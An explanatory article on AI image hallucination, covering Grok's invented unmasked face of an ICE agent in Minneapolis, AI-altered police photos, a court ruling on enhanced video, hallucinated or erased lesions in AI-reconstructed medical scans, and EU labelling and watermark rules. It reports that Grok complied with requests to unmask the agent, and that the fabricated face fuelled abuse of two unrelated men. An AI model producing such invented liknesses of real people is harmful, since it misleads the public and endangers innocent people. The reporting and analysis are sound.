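Police in Leesburg, Virginia, seem to have seen this risk when they looked for a man who had robbed a tobacco shop. They knew from a grainy image and witness statements that he wore a Baltimore Ravens sweatshirt with a five on it. They had ChatGPT draw the clothing more clearly and deliberately cropped out the face it had rendered, according to FOX 5 DC's *Police use AI to highlight clothing of suspect*. A picture used this way illustrates a description that the police already have, but it could still mislead if the generator added a stripe or pocket to the sweatshirt that nobody had seen.

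### A face for a masked agent

On 7 January 2026, a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Nicole Good, 37, as she started to drive away from agents in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed the shooting, and within hours X users were uploading frames from the videos and asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the agent's mask.

Grok complied and filled in the missing part of the face. Duke, in *Fact Check*, found one post whose caption said that Grok had made the picture. Another user posted a version without that explanation and asked whether anyone had seen the man. Tuquero (2026), in *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*, reported that a Facebook post told readers to call the Minneapolis police immediately. The pictures differed from one another. In some the man was smiling, and in some he held his phone with both hands.

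The name Steve Grove began to circulate with the face. MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* reported that it was unclear where the name had come from, but by the next morning at least two men called Steve Grove were targets of public anger. Neither had any connection with the shooting.

One owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, and woke up to find his Facebook page under attack. He told Tuquero that he had never been to Minnesota and didn't work for ICE. Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. The other was the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which suspected a "coordinated online disinformation campaign". Several news organisations, including the *Star Tribune*, soon identified the agent as someone else. Court documents about an earlier incident, in which a car had dragged the agent, supported this.

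It is difficult to say how much of the harm came from the face and how much from the name. The publisher is a public figure whose photograph anyone could have looked up, so a name alone was apparently enough to attract abuse. But Tuquero found that the gun shop owner did resemble the man in the AI pictures. The resemblance was a coincidence, but to someone who took the picture for a photograph, it would have seemed to confirm the identification.

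If the *Star Tribune* was right that there was a campaign, some of the people who spread the name were lying. The user who credited Grok in the caption was open about the picture's source, and probably believed it was at least a rough likeness. Once people copied the picture without its caption, nobody who saw it could tell how it had been made.

### Why no model can recover a covered face

Many different faces fit the same visible pixels. Let $y$ be the visible part of the photograph, and let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two complete faces that match it exactly but differ under the mask. Bayes' rule gives their relative probability:

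$$\frac{p(x_1\mid y)}{p(x_2\mid y)}=\frac{p(y\mid x_1)\,p(x_1)}{p(y\mid x_2)\,p(x_2)}=\frac{p(x_1)}{p(x_2)}$$

Both faces would produce the same visible part, so $p(y\mid x_1)$ and $p(y\mid x_2)$ are equal and cancel. The photograph therefore can't distinguish between the two faces, and the remaining ratio depends only on how common each face is in the distribution the model has learned.

The visible part does narrow the choice, since eyes, forehead and build suggest an age and a sex, and a good model will draw a jaw to suit them. If they narrowed it to 1,000 men who fit equally well, and the model could draw only those men's faces, one request would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right face, and ten requests would have about a 1% chance. The actual chance is lower because the model can also draw faces that belong to nobody.

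Running the same request several times is a useful check. If the jaw changes from one picture to the next, the model is inventing it. But a jaw that stays the same may also be invented, because a model strongly biased toward one kind of jaw will draw it every time, whoever is behind the mask.

A sharp picture can even be further from the truth than a blurred one. Let $x$ be the true face, $\hat{x}$ the face that the model draws and $m$ the average of all the faces that fit, each weighted by its probability. For a perfect model, $x$ and $\hat{x}$ are two independent draws from the same distribution, and so

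$$\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|x-m\|^2+\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}-m\|^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\|x-m\|^2$$

The drawn face looks real, but pixel by pixel it has twice the expected squared error of the average. The average would look like a smear, and nobody would mistake it for a photograph of a particular man. Hany Farid, who analyses digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote to NPR that an enhanced face may be visually clear but "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification".

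A model trained on photographs of the agent might have matched his eyes to them and reproduced the rest of his face, as is possible for a film star. But the covered part of the face would then come from those other photographs, not from the masked one, and a user cannot tell a reproduced face from an invented one.

The other objection is that investigators do legitimately recover detail from poor video. Each frame captures a slightly different sample of the same number plate, and a program can combine them into a sharper picture than any one frame. This works because every frame contributes real measurements. Combining frames can't reveal the agent's face if he is masked in all of them, and Duke found no footage or photograph from the scene showing him without the mask.

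### Overwritten or never there

In Westbrook and Vancouver, the AI editor replaced what the camera had accurately recorded, whereas in Minneapolis the camera never recorded the lower half of the face. The difference mostly affects what people can do about the error afterwards.

| Case | What the camera recorded | What the AI picture showed | What could settle the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westbrook | Legible labels and all the items | Gibberish on the labels, some items gone | The original photograph |
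| Vancouver | Banknotes, with the names of the accused | Apparently $50 bills marked "20" | The original photograph |
| Auckland | A blurred Fender bass | A Squier logo | The instrument and its serial number |
| Minneapolis | A masked face | A complete, invented face | Evidence from outside the picture |

An overwritten photograph is easy to repair if somebody has kept the original, and a program can show every change by subtracting one image from the other. Judging by the scores for newer models, this kind of error will become rarer as AI editors improve.

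A better generator would not improve the masked face in the same way. It would draw skin and stubble more convincingly, but it would have no more information about the man than Grok had, so the error would be just as large and harder to spot.

The Auckland case falls between the two. The blur had destroyed part of the logo, but if it left enough to tell one brand from another, a careful person might still read the logo in the original. The police had traced the stolen bass by matching its serial number to an online listing, so they never depended on the picture.

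The worst documented harms in these cases are the abuse of two innocent men and one man's loss of his account. The police departments embarrassed themselves, and Westbrook's also misinformed the public for several hours. None of the reports describes a wrongful arrest or a witness who identified the wrong person because of an enhanced picture. They quote many angry commenters, but nobody measured whether trust in the police fell.

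People fear more serious changes, and News Wire points out that a tool that adds a brand name to a guitar could also alter a number plate, a jacket or a face. Commenters would be much less likely to catch these changes, since a wrong digit on a number plate, for example, looks just like a right one. They recognised a Squier because many people know guitars, and they noticed gibberish because everyone can read.

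### Enhanced pictures in court

The altered photographs from Westbrook, Vancouver and Auckland were made for social media, where nobody has to prove that a picture is accurate. American courts do ask for such proof. One of the best-known rulings on AI enhancement came in *State of Washington v. Puloka*, a murder case in King County. An editor had used commercial AI software to sharpen a bystander's phone video of the shooting, and in March 2024 Judge Leroy McCullough refused to let the defence show the sharpened version to the jury.

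Washington's courts apply the *Frye* test, which requires a new scientific method to be generally accepted by experts in the field. The judge found that forensic video analysts had not accepted AI enhancement. He objected that the software used opaque methods to represent what the model "thinks" should be in the picture, and he expected the enhanced video to confuse the jury and lead to a trial within the trial about the software. The original video remained available to both sides.

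One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, and another judge might admit an enhanced picture if an expert could explain exactly what the program had done. But the first judge's reasoning applies more strongly to an unmasked face than to a sharpened video, because the sharpening software started from pixels that showed the disputed events, while Grok had no pixels of the face behind the mask.

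Even if a court excludes an enhanced picture, the picture may already have influenced a witness. Someone who sees an AI-sharpened picture of a suspect on a sheriff's Facebook page could easily pick the man who looks most like it from a line-up a week later. The jury would hear that the witness had recognised him, but not that the witness had seen the picture.

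## Medical images with invented or missing disease

Two main kinds of AI software can add false signs of disease to a medical scan or remove real ones. Reconstruction software builds a picture from incomplete measurements, so that a patient spends less time in the scanner or receives less radiation. Translation software uses one kind of scan, such as an MRI, to estimate what another kind, such as a PET scan, would show. In both cases, the doctor usually has no true picture to compare with the result.

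### Tumours that followed the training data

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave an early demonstration of the problem in image translation. They trained networks to turn FLAIR scans of the brain into T1-weighted scans, two kinds of MRI that show the same tissue with different contrast. Half of their 1,700 synthetic slices were healthy and half had tumours, and they kept 300 for testing. They varied the share of tumour slices in the T1 training images from 0% to 100% in 11 steps.

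They did this with three training methods, which made 33 networks in all. The first, CycleGAN, learns from unpaired scans, so the FLAIR images could stay half healthy while the T1 images changed. A second network, the discriminator, tries to distinguish translated scans from real T1 scans, and the translator learns to defeat it. CycleGAN also penalises any difference between a scan $a$ and the result of translating it to T1 and back:

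$$\left|f_{\text{back}}(f_{\text{T1}}(a))-a\right|$$

The second method, a conditional GAN, also has a discriminator but learns from paired scans of the same brain. The third has no discriminator and is trained to reduce the L1 loss, which is the pixel difference between its output and the true T1 scan.

A discriminator rewards translations that resemble the real T1 scans as a set. If a share $p$ of the incoming scans and a share $q$ of the T1 training scans show tumours, a perfect match requires the translator to change the diagnosis in at least a share $|p-q|$ of cases. With $p=0.5$ and $q=0$, it has to erase every tumour. Requiring the network to translate each image back to the original doesn't prevent this, because the network can encode the tumour elsewhere in the translated image and use that information to restore it.

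Cohen and colleagues used a separate classifier to label the translated test scans. It labelled more of CycleGAN's scans as tumours when tumours made up a larger share of the T1 training images, and some of the added tumours were hard to spot. The labels for the conditional GAN's scans varied less, but its pixel errors changed with the training mix. The L1 networks were the least biased. They failed clearly only when they had seen no tumours in training and then had to translate a scan with one.

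The classifier was only 80% accurate, so the trend matters more than the exact shares. The most extreme training sets were also deliberately exaggerated, although a real one could easily lack a rare disease. Cohen and colleagues advised doctors not to interpret translated scans directly, but did not object to using them to train other software.

### Guessing function from anatomy

Balanced data can't fix a translation if the first scan lacks information that the second would contain. PET and SPECT scans show where a radioactive tracer collects, and so how tissue is working, while MRI and CT mainly show its structure. Function can change before structure does. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) shows a PET image, generated from an MRI scan, that has falsely high glucose uptake towards the side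 and back of the brain. Alzheimer's disease typically lowers uptake there, so the error could hide the disease.

Granstedt, Kc and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations in medical devices*, also say that hallucinations must be expected when generating CT from PET, and they advise against using generative models for such tasks. Xia and colleagues see a better use in tasks where no doctor reads the generated scan for signs of disease, such as estimating a CT scan from MRI so that software can correct a PET scan for the radiation that the body absorbs.

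Xia and colleagues also show false lesions in PET scans that AI had denoised, and false blood-flow patterns in SPECT scans of the heart. They attribute some of these errors to skewed training data. If many training scans show liver lesions, for example, a network may add one to a healthy liver. The examples don't show how often such errors occur, and the researchers know of no nuclear medicine dataset with labeled hallucinations on which to test a detector. They call only invented abnormalities "hallucinations" and call a missing lesion an "illusion". Most of the other researchers in this section count both as hallucinations, since both misrepresent the patient's body.

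### What the scanner did not measure

An MRI scanner records an image's spatial frequencies, from broad shapes to fine detail, rather than its pixels. A shorter scan skips some of these frequencies. According to *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026), a fully measured scan would take several hours, while patients typically spend a few minutes in the machine.

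Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, split the true picture $\theta$ into two parts:

$$\theta=\theta_{\text{meas}}+\theta_{\text{null}}$$

The measurements reliably determine the first part. They contain no usable information about the second part, so the software has to fill it in using assumptions about what scans look like. A neural network gets those assumptions from its training data.

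Two pixels are enough to show the consequences. Suppose that the scanner measures only their sum, $s$, and the software has to supply their difference, $d$:

$$\begin{pmatrix}x_1\\x_2\end{pmatrix}=\frac{s}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}+\frac{d}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The first term is the measured part and the second is the unmeasured part. Healthy tissue might be $(5,5)$, with a difference of 0, and a small lesion $(8,2)$, with a difference of 6. Both sum to 10, so the measurement is the same.

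Now suppose that one patient in ten has the lesion and that the network draws a plausible picture at random. It draws a lesion with probability $q$, the share of its training scans that contain one, regardless of the patient's condition. So it invents a lesion in $0.9q$ of all scans and misses a real one in $0.1(1-q)$ of them.

| Lesions in the training scans | Scans with an invented lesion | Scans with a missed lesion |
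|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 9% |
| 50% | 45% | 5% |

Even when the training scans match the patients exactly, 18% of the pictures are wrong. Adding more diseased scans to teach the network what disease looks like makes it miss fewer lesions but invent far more. Every picture still sums to 10, so comparing it with the measurement reveals no error.

The network could avoid choosing by producing something in between. A difference of 3 is wrong by 3 whichever patient is in the scanner, and any other guess $\hat d$ does worse for one of them:

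$$\max\left(|\hat d-0|,\;|\hat d-6|\right)\ge 3$$

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling et al., 2026) proves a general form of this limit. The worst error is at least half the distance between the two most different images that fit the measurements. A network that is very accurate for one of those images will therefore hallucinate when the other is the correct one.

Noise widens the range of images that fit the measurements. Iagaru and colleagues trained networks to enlarge small, blurred images of handwritten digits, leaving the digits 1, 3 and 4 out of the training set. Without noise, the network made no hallucinations in the first 100 test images and accurately restored the digits it had never seen. With noise, it hallucinated and turned one 4 into a 9, so the gap in the training data did harm only when the measurements fit more than one image.

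The researchers then looked for medical details that fast MRI can't detect. They added or removed blood vessels in brain scans, or added a cyst near the centre of the brain, and adjusted each change so that it left almost no trace in a scan with one eighth of the usual measurements. The edited scans still looked realistic, but none of the changes appeared in the network's reconstructions. A patient with that cyst could have received an image that didn't show it. A larger mass left a clear trace in the measurements. This offers some protection, because software that keeps its images consistent with the measurements can't invent such a mass. The test used eightfold acceleration, while most commercial tools accelerate scans two- to fourfold.

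### Counting false structures

Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a detector for small local errors. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, divide a processed scan and a fully measured reference into matching patches. For each ring $q$ of spatial frequencies, they compute how well the two patches agree:

$$\text{FRC}(q)=\frac{\sum \hat f_1\,\hat f_2^{*}}{\sqrt{\sum|\hat f_1|^2\,\sum|\hat f_2|^2}}$$

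Here $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$ are the Fourier transforms of the two patches, the star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the ring. Two patches always differ in their finest detail because of noise. The detector flags a patch if the two also disagree in detail coarser than a limit the researchers set using known hallucinations.

They tested it on CT images that networks had enlarged fourfold and on MRI scans from a third of the usual measurements.

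| Scan and method | Patches flagged |
|---|---|
| CT, ordinary interpolation | 36.8% to 39.0% |
| CT, first network (SRGAN) | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| CT, second network (SR-WGAN) | 4.2% to 7.5% |
| MRI, full measurements, no AI | 1.0% |
| MRI, half the measurements, no AI | 11.2% |
| MRI, a third of the measurements, no AI | 30.6% |
| MRI, a third of the measurements, neural network | 21.9% |
| MRI, a third of the measurements, older mathematical method | 21.4% |

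The higher figure in each CT range comes from scans with a sharper texture than those in the networks' training data. The MRI network was trained on scans of adults and tested on only four scans of children (196 patches).

The networks' images had fewer flagged patches than those the simplest methods made from the same data. But the network did not recover what the shorter MRI scan had lost, since its images still had about twice as many flagged patches as a plain scan with half the measurements. A doctor can usually recognise the blur or ghosting of a simple method, but one CT network turned a single loop of bowel into two, and elsewhere made fat look like air. Radiologists look for even small amounts of air where there should be none.

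The shares include over-smoothing and other minor changes, so they are not rates of false disease. The detector also missed some errors. It needs a fully measured reference, which a hospital using fast scans won't have, so it is more useful for testing software before sale than for checking a patient's scan.

Ordinary quality scores did worse. The second CT network scored better than the first on every standard measure but had more flagged patches. Another proposed measure of hallucination, which compares the statistics of whole images, gave the MRI network's images better scores than the fully measured scans.

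*A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) suggests showing doctors a map of the software's uncertainty beside each image. But if the network's training images contained no lesions, it would draw healthy tissue in place of a lesion every time, and the map would show no uncertainty there.

### What faster scans offer

The benefits of AI reconstruction are easier to measure than its errors. *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans* reports that a brain sequence took 2 minutes 37 seconds with AI reconstruction, down from 3 minutes 51 seconds. *Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* reports twice the resolution within each slice, in slightly less total time. Shorter scans are easier for patients in pain and leave less time for movement to blur the image.

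*The current status of AI-accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller et al., 2025) reviews a comparison of two commercial tools over 7,346 examinations. One tool cut scanning time by up to 53% and the time each patient spent in the room by up to 41%. The other cut scanning time by up to 27% but did little to shorten patients' time in the room.

The main benefit of AI reconstruction for CT is a lower radiation dose. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* reports that it can preserve or improve detection of faint lesions at moderate dose reductions. With larger reductions, small faint lesions may become harder to see even though the image has less noise.

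The risk likewise depends on how much a hospital uses the tool to speed up scans. Haller et al. consider hallucinations "probably rare" at the two- to fourfold acceleration in common use, but at extreme rates even large brain tumours can disappear from the image. They add that doctors once had similar fears about compressed sensing, an earlier way of reconstructing MRI from fewer measurements, which is now routine. One author holds stock or options in Subtle Medical, which sells AI software for scans.

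The evidence on small lesions is thin. Of 93 studies of commercial tools, with more than 12,000 patients in total, only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions. Most measured noise and visual quality, which can improve even as a lesion becomes fainter. In one study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, accelerated scans had a sensitivity of 92%, and the lesions most likely to be missed were faint and under 4 millimetres across.

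AI-accelerated MRI can also change the measurements that software takes from scans. In patients with multiple sclerosis, it lowered the measured volume of the whole brain by 0.9% and raised that of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, by 4%. A healthy brain loses about 1% of its volume a year and a brain with Alzheimer's disease about 3%, so switching to AI-accelerated scans between two appointments could make a disease seem to progress faster or slower than it does.

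### Whether radiologists notice

Haller et al. think that radiologists can probably recognise a hallucination by its unnatural shape, or because it appears in only one slice or one type of scan. They call this a hypothesis and say researchers still need to design a study to test it. Xia et al., however, warn that hallucinations may mislead even experienced readers without a reference image.

A clinical study that Iagaru and colleagues quote supports both views. It tested Deep Resolve Boost, Siemens's commercial reconstruction software, on accelerated brain scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, yet 84.8% of the accelerated sequences had new artifacts. In two patients, new marks in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for disease. Other scans from the same examinations, including detailed 3D images, showed no lesions there.

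Cross-checking therefore worked, but it required those other scans. Not every artifact is a hallucination, so 84.8% is not the share of scans with false disease. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with Haller et al.'s statement that nobody has reported hallucinations from commercial tools under recommended protocols, unless the protocol used here didn't follow those recommendations.

In one patient, small brain metastases seemed to vanish on a follow-up scan that used a commercial AI method, then reappeared on the next standard scan. A doctor who saw only the middle scan could have concluded that treatment was working. In another patient, an accelerated scan of the spine suggested a possible tumour, but a standard scan several days later looked normal. The shorter scan may have changed the contrast, so the AI did not necessarily cause the apparent tumour.

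### The evidence regulators ask for

The FDA has cleared several commercial AI products for medical imaging. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices doesn't mention hallucination, according to Xia and colleagues. It recommends evaluating a device's performance using measures such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It also recommends likelihood ratios, which show how much a positive or negative result should change a doctor's estimate of the chance that the patient is ill.

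These measures are closer to what patients need than a score for sharpness, but they can easily miss rare errors. If software invents a lesion in 1% of healthy scans, a test on 300 healthy scans still has about a 5% chance of containing none:

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049$$

Granstedt and colleagues, who also work at the FDA, recommend judging a device by whether people or programs can still perform a medical task with its images, such as finding a lesion. Kc and colleagues argue that such tests cover only the tasks the testers chose, while hallucinations are unpredictable. Their detector could catch some of the hallucinations these tests miss, but their paper presents their own views, not FDA policy.

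After clearing a device, the FDA relies on adverse event reports and on follow-up studies that it requires for some devices. It doesn't require radiology departments to monitor AI continuously. The American College of Radiology has started a monitoring programme, Assess-AI, partly in the hope of influencing legislation.

Haller et al. warn that radiologists may be held responsible for errors they cannot check for. An accelerated sequence normally replaces the slower one, so nobody takes the standard scan that would expose a false lesion. Some tools let the radiologist see the image before AI processing, but others are built into the scanner and show only the processed image.

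### Harm to patients

None of these studies reports that a hallucinated scan injured a patient. The closest cases are the vanishing metastases, the suspected spinal tumour and the false marks in the temporal lobes, and in all three another scan revealed the error. Granstedt and colleagues also cite a 2024 report by Bosbach and colleagues, in which AI reconstruction added false cartilage damage to an MRI scan of a joint.

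The lack of documented injuries is weak evidence of safety, because a doctor would rarely trace a wrong diagnosis to the reconstruction software. If the software removes a small tumour from an image and a later scan shows it, the tumour will look new. An invented lesion is more likely to be discovered, since a biopsy or repeat scan would find nothing, but the patient would already have had the test.

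## Warnings and labels: what users are told and what they do

A radiologist who doubts an AI-processed scan can often order another one, but people who use image, video or sound generators usually have only a developer's warning or an AI label. An AI label is a visible or machine-readable mark showing that AI generated or altered the content. A warning helps if it points to errors the user can check for. European law now requires AI labels in many cases, but they don't show whether the content is accurate.

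### How specific developers' warnings are

Developers' documents differ greatly in how much they reveal about errors. Most are more precise than the NExT-GPT paper's advice to interpret results carefully.

| Document | Errors it names | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| NExT-GPT paper | "Low-quality or hallucinated content" | Nothing about these errors |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 model card | Unreadable text, poor faces, wrong combinations of objects | Nothing about these errors |
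| OpenAI's GPT-4o System Card | Speech in a voice OpenAI had not approved | How many deviations the safeguard caught |
| Meta's SeamlessM4T papers | Insults that the speaker never uttered | Share of translations affected |
| InsightTok paper | Damaged lettering and faces | Share of text still readable, likeness of faces |

Users may not learn what they need to know even from a precise figure. OpenAI's 100% figure measures how well its safeguard caught the wrong voice in internal tests, but it doesn't show how often the model used one. Meta's advice not to rely on translation systems alone in legal and medical decisions is easier to follow, because a hospital can book an interpreter without knowing which sentence the system would have got wrong.

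These warnings are all in technical documents, which someone adding a badge to a photograph is unlikely to open. The officer in Westbrook needed a notice beside the editing tool, warning him that it might redraw the whole picture and advising him to compare the result with the original.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) take a similar view of notices that tell people they are dealing with an AI system. A statement only in the terms and conditions or the documentation is not enough, and neither is a general remark that a website's services use AI. The Commission also warns of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring a notice that appears everywhere, and expects reminders in riskier settings such as health advice. These rules don't cover warnings about errors, but the same reasoning applies to them.

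### What careful interpretation requires

How much users can check depends on what they have to compare the output with. The first-aid teacher has the request and the pencil outline, and can look up the bones in an anatomy book. The people who saw the masked agent's invented face had nothing to compare it with.

Even when a reference exists, a general warning makes for slow work. A human hand has 27 bones. If a diagram mislabels one of them and the teacher checks them in random order, finding the mistake takes 14 checks on average:

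$$\frac{27+1}{2}=14$$

Suppose the developer had warned that the generator garbles small labels, and the mistake was in the label on one of the eight small wrist bones. The teacher would find the mistake after 4.5 checks on average by checking those labels first. The warning would be less useful if the mistake were a clearly printed but wrong name on a finger bone, because the teacher would check the wrist first and find nothing.

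A system can also express doubt about a particular answer. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's overreliance on answers from language models. The result is encouraging, but it concerns text. A picture has no obvious place for such a phrase, and a finger that may be wrong looks as solid as the others. Some of the measures that researchers use to filter out malformed hands could perhaps trigger a warning for an individual picture, though they would miss errors that a model makes consistently.

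Users notice many errors. Li and colleagues analysed 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven text chatbots, and problems with validity and reliability were the risk people reported most often. Complaints only include errors that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many wrong answers people accepted.

Asking another AI system to check a picture is unreliable. In a trial by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, chatbots made 39 major errors in five months when testers asked about false claims circulating online. Most of the models wrongly described an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window as real. Some chatbots corrected themselves days later, but only after people had checked the claims, and they often cited Full Fact's own articles. The trial used claims that were already causing confusion, and the error rate can't be calculated without the number of questions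 asked.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets out who must disclose the use of AI. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it under their own name, from deployers, who use one professionally. These are its main duties for generated content and chatbots.

| What it covers | Who must act | What they must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and other interactive systems | Provider | Inform people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
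| Generated or altered images, video, audio and text | Provider | Add a machine-readable mark and make detection possible | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Deep fakes | Deployer | Disclose the use of AI visibly or audibly | 2 August 2026 |
| Text informing the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose the use of AI, unless a person reviews the text and someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

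The later date comes from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gave providers four extra months to mark the output of systems already on the market before 2 August. It did not delay the labelling of deep fakes. Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* on 2 December that the extra time had run out. Providers that fail to mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

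In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that describes practical ways to comply. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) says the code's main demand on providers is "multilayered" marking, meaning several kinds of mark on the same output. Signing the code can help a company demonstrate compliance, but the European Union states that such codes don't create a legal presumption of it. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

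Article 50's duty to label applies to deployers, and a person who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Someone in the EU who had a chatbot unmask an agent and posted the face from a personal account would therefore not have to label it, though the chatbot's provider would still have to mark the file. A social media platform that only carries other people's pictures is not a deployer either, but the European Commission strongly encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

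### How a machine-readable mark works

The simplest mark is metadata, a note stored in the file alongside the picture. To stop anyone from forging the note, a provider can compute a short code, called a hash, from the picture and the note together, then sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed it and that nothing has changed since, because altering even one pixel changes the hash. But a screenshot copies the pixels without the note, so the information is easily lost.

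A watermark is part of the picture itself. In a simple version, a secret key generates a pattern $w$ that assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to each pixel at random, and the program adds a faint copy of the pattern to the picture $x$:

$$x_i' = x_i+\alpha w_i$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pattern. To look for it, a detector subtracts the picture's average brightness, multiplies each pixel by its value in the pattern and averages the results. In an unmarked picture, the positive and negative products nearly cancel. In a marked one, they average about $\alpha$. The number of standard deviations by which the mark stands out is

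$$z=\frac{\alpha\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels and $\sigma$ is how much brightness varies across the picture. Take a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with $\sigma=50$ and a pattern that changes each pixel by only one level out of 255. The formula gives

$$z=\frac{512}{50}\approx10.2$$

A detector with a threshold of four standard deviations would find this mark easily and would wrongly flag only about three in 100,000 unmarked pictures. If someone cropped the picture to 128 by 128 pixels, $z$ would fall to about 2.6 and the detector would miss the mark, even if it were given the crop's original position. Practical watermarks can use more robust patterns, but they involve the same trade-off between visibility, false alarms and resistance to damage. An AI editor that redraws the whole picture could remove the pattern altogether.

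A provider can also keep a log or fingerprint of each output and compare later pictures against it. The European Commission accepts any of these techniques, or a combination, if the result is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Combining them is useful because a screenshot removes metadata but may leave a watermark intact.

Providers must also make a detection tool available to people who may see the content, with results that people can read. In the Commission's interpretation, a provider has to supply the information when a person decides to verify the content and opens the tool. Someone who mistakes a generated picture for a photograph may never check it, in which case the mark doesn't help them.

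Deployers therefore can't rely on the hidden mark when they publish a deep fake. They have to add a label that people can see or hear without special software or extra steps. Full Fact's *Fact checks election candidate’s AI videos and clips of Muslims praying* describes AI-generated videos of a Scottish parliamentary candidate meeting voters and visiting a hospital. The posts called each video an "illustrative AI scene", but the original ones said so only at the end of the caption. Britain is outside the EU, but a label that viewers must expand a caption to find would fit badly with the EU standard. The police in Vancouver labelled their altered picture "made with AI" on X but not on Facebook.

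### Why a label can't show what is wrong

Article 50's definition of a deep fake comes close to addressing accuracy. It covers AI-generated or manipulated images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear "authentic or truthful". The European Commission explains that authenticity concerns a picture's origin and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is factually correct. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, so a European police force that published a photograph like Westbrook's, believing that AI had only added a badge, could have published a deep fake.

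"Existing" also covers things that could plausibly exist, so it includes an invented but realistic person but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. The Commission excludes scenes that defy the laws of physics only if they have no potential to mislead. The clip of two blocks reaching the bottom of a ramp at different times breaks a physical law but looks believable, so this exclusion shouldn't apply to it.

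But the deployer has to disclose only that AI generated or manipulated the content. A label on the Westbrook photograph would have been correct, but readers still wouldn't have known whether AI had changed the badge, the bags or the lettering. Providers may use methods that record a file's editing history, but the Commission doesn't require them to keep a full one. Even a complete history might record only that someone asked for a badge, since the changes to the labels on the drugs were unintentional.

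Bayes' rule shows why a label can't separate accurate AI pictures from inaccurate ones:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{label})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{label})}=\frac{P(\text{label}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{label}\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}$$

If every AI picture has a label, the label doesn't change the odds that a particular AI picture contains an error. Suppose that 20 of 100 labelled diagrams contain an error. A reader who ignores the label accepts all 20 faulty diagrams, and one who rejects every labelled diagram loses 80 good ones. A reader who checks each diagram can do better than either, but needs a reference to check against.

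The label is still useful when a reader is comparing AI pictures with photographs. If AI pictures are wrong more often, a label is a reason to look more closely. A label on the invented face in Minneapolis might have led people to stop treating it as a photograph of a particular man.

Labels also affect how readers should judge pictures that don't have one. Suppose that AI made 30% of the pictures in a news feed and that 80% of those have a label. The chance that an unlabelled picture is AI-generated is

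$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.7+0.3\times0.2}\approx7.9\%$$

The missing label lowers the chance that the picture is AI-generated from 30% to about 8%, so it is useful evidence. But a reader who treats a missing label as proof of a real photograph would be wrong about one unlabelled picture in 13. Those pictures may be the riskiest, because people who want to deceive have the strongest reason to remove a label.

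### Edits that seem too small to label

The marking duty doesn't apply to AI that assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter the material or its meaning. *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, by the law firm William Fry, lists "technical enhancement" among the exemptions. The Commission likewise says that noise reduction, colour correction and similar adjustments may be too minor to make a picture a deep fake, depending on their effect. This is sensible, because people would learn to ignore labels if every brightened photograph carried one.

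Hallucinations make the exception hard to apply. Sharpening the blurred bass guitar in Auckland sounds like a technical enhancement, but it isn't one if it put a new logo on the instrument. Staff who don't notice such a change will think the picture needs no label, so the publisher may have to find the error first. A stricter policy, such as the one the Auckland staff member broke, avoids this problem only if people follow it.

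Under a separate exception for police work, Article 50 does not require a deep fake label when the law authorises the use of the AI system to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. A photograph of seized drugs on a police Facebook page serves mainly as publicity, so it probably wouldn't qualify. An enhanced picture of a suspect in an appeal for witnesses might qualify if a national law authorised the enhancement. The picture could then appear without a label, even though it might lead a witness to identify the wrong person. Other rules on evidence and disclosure in criminal cases would still apply.

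### How much false AI content fact-checkers see

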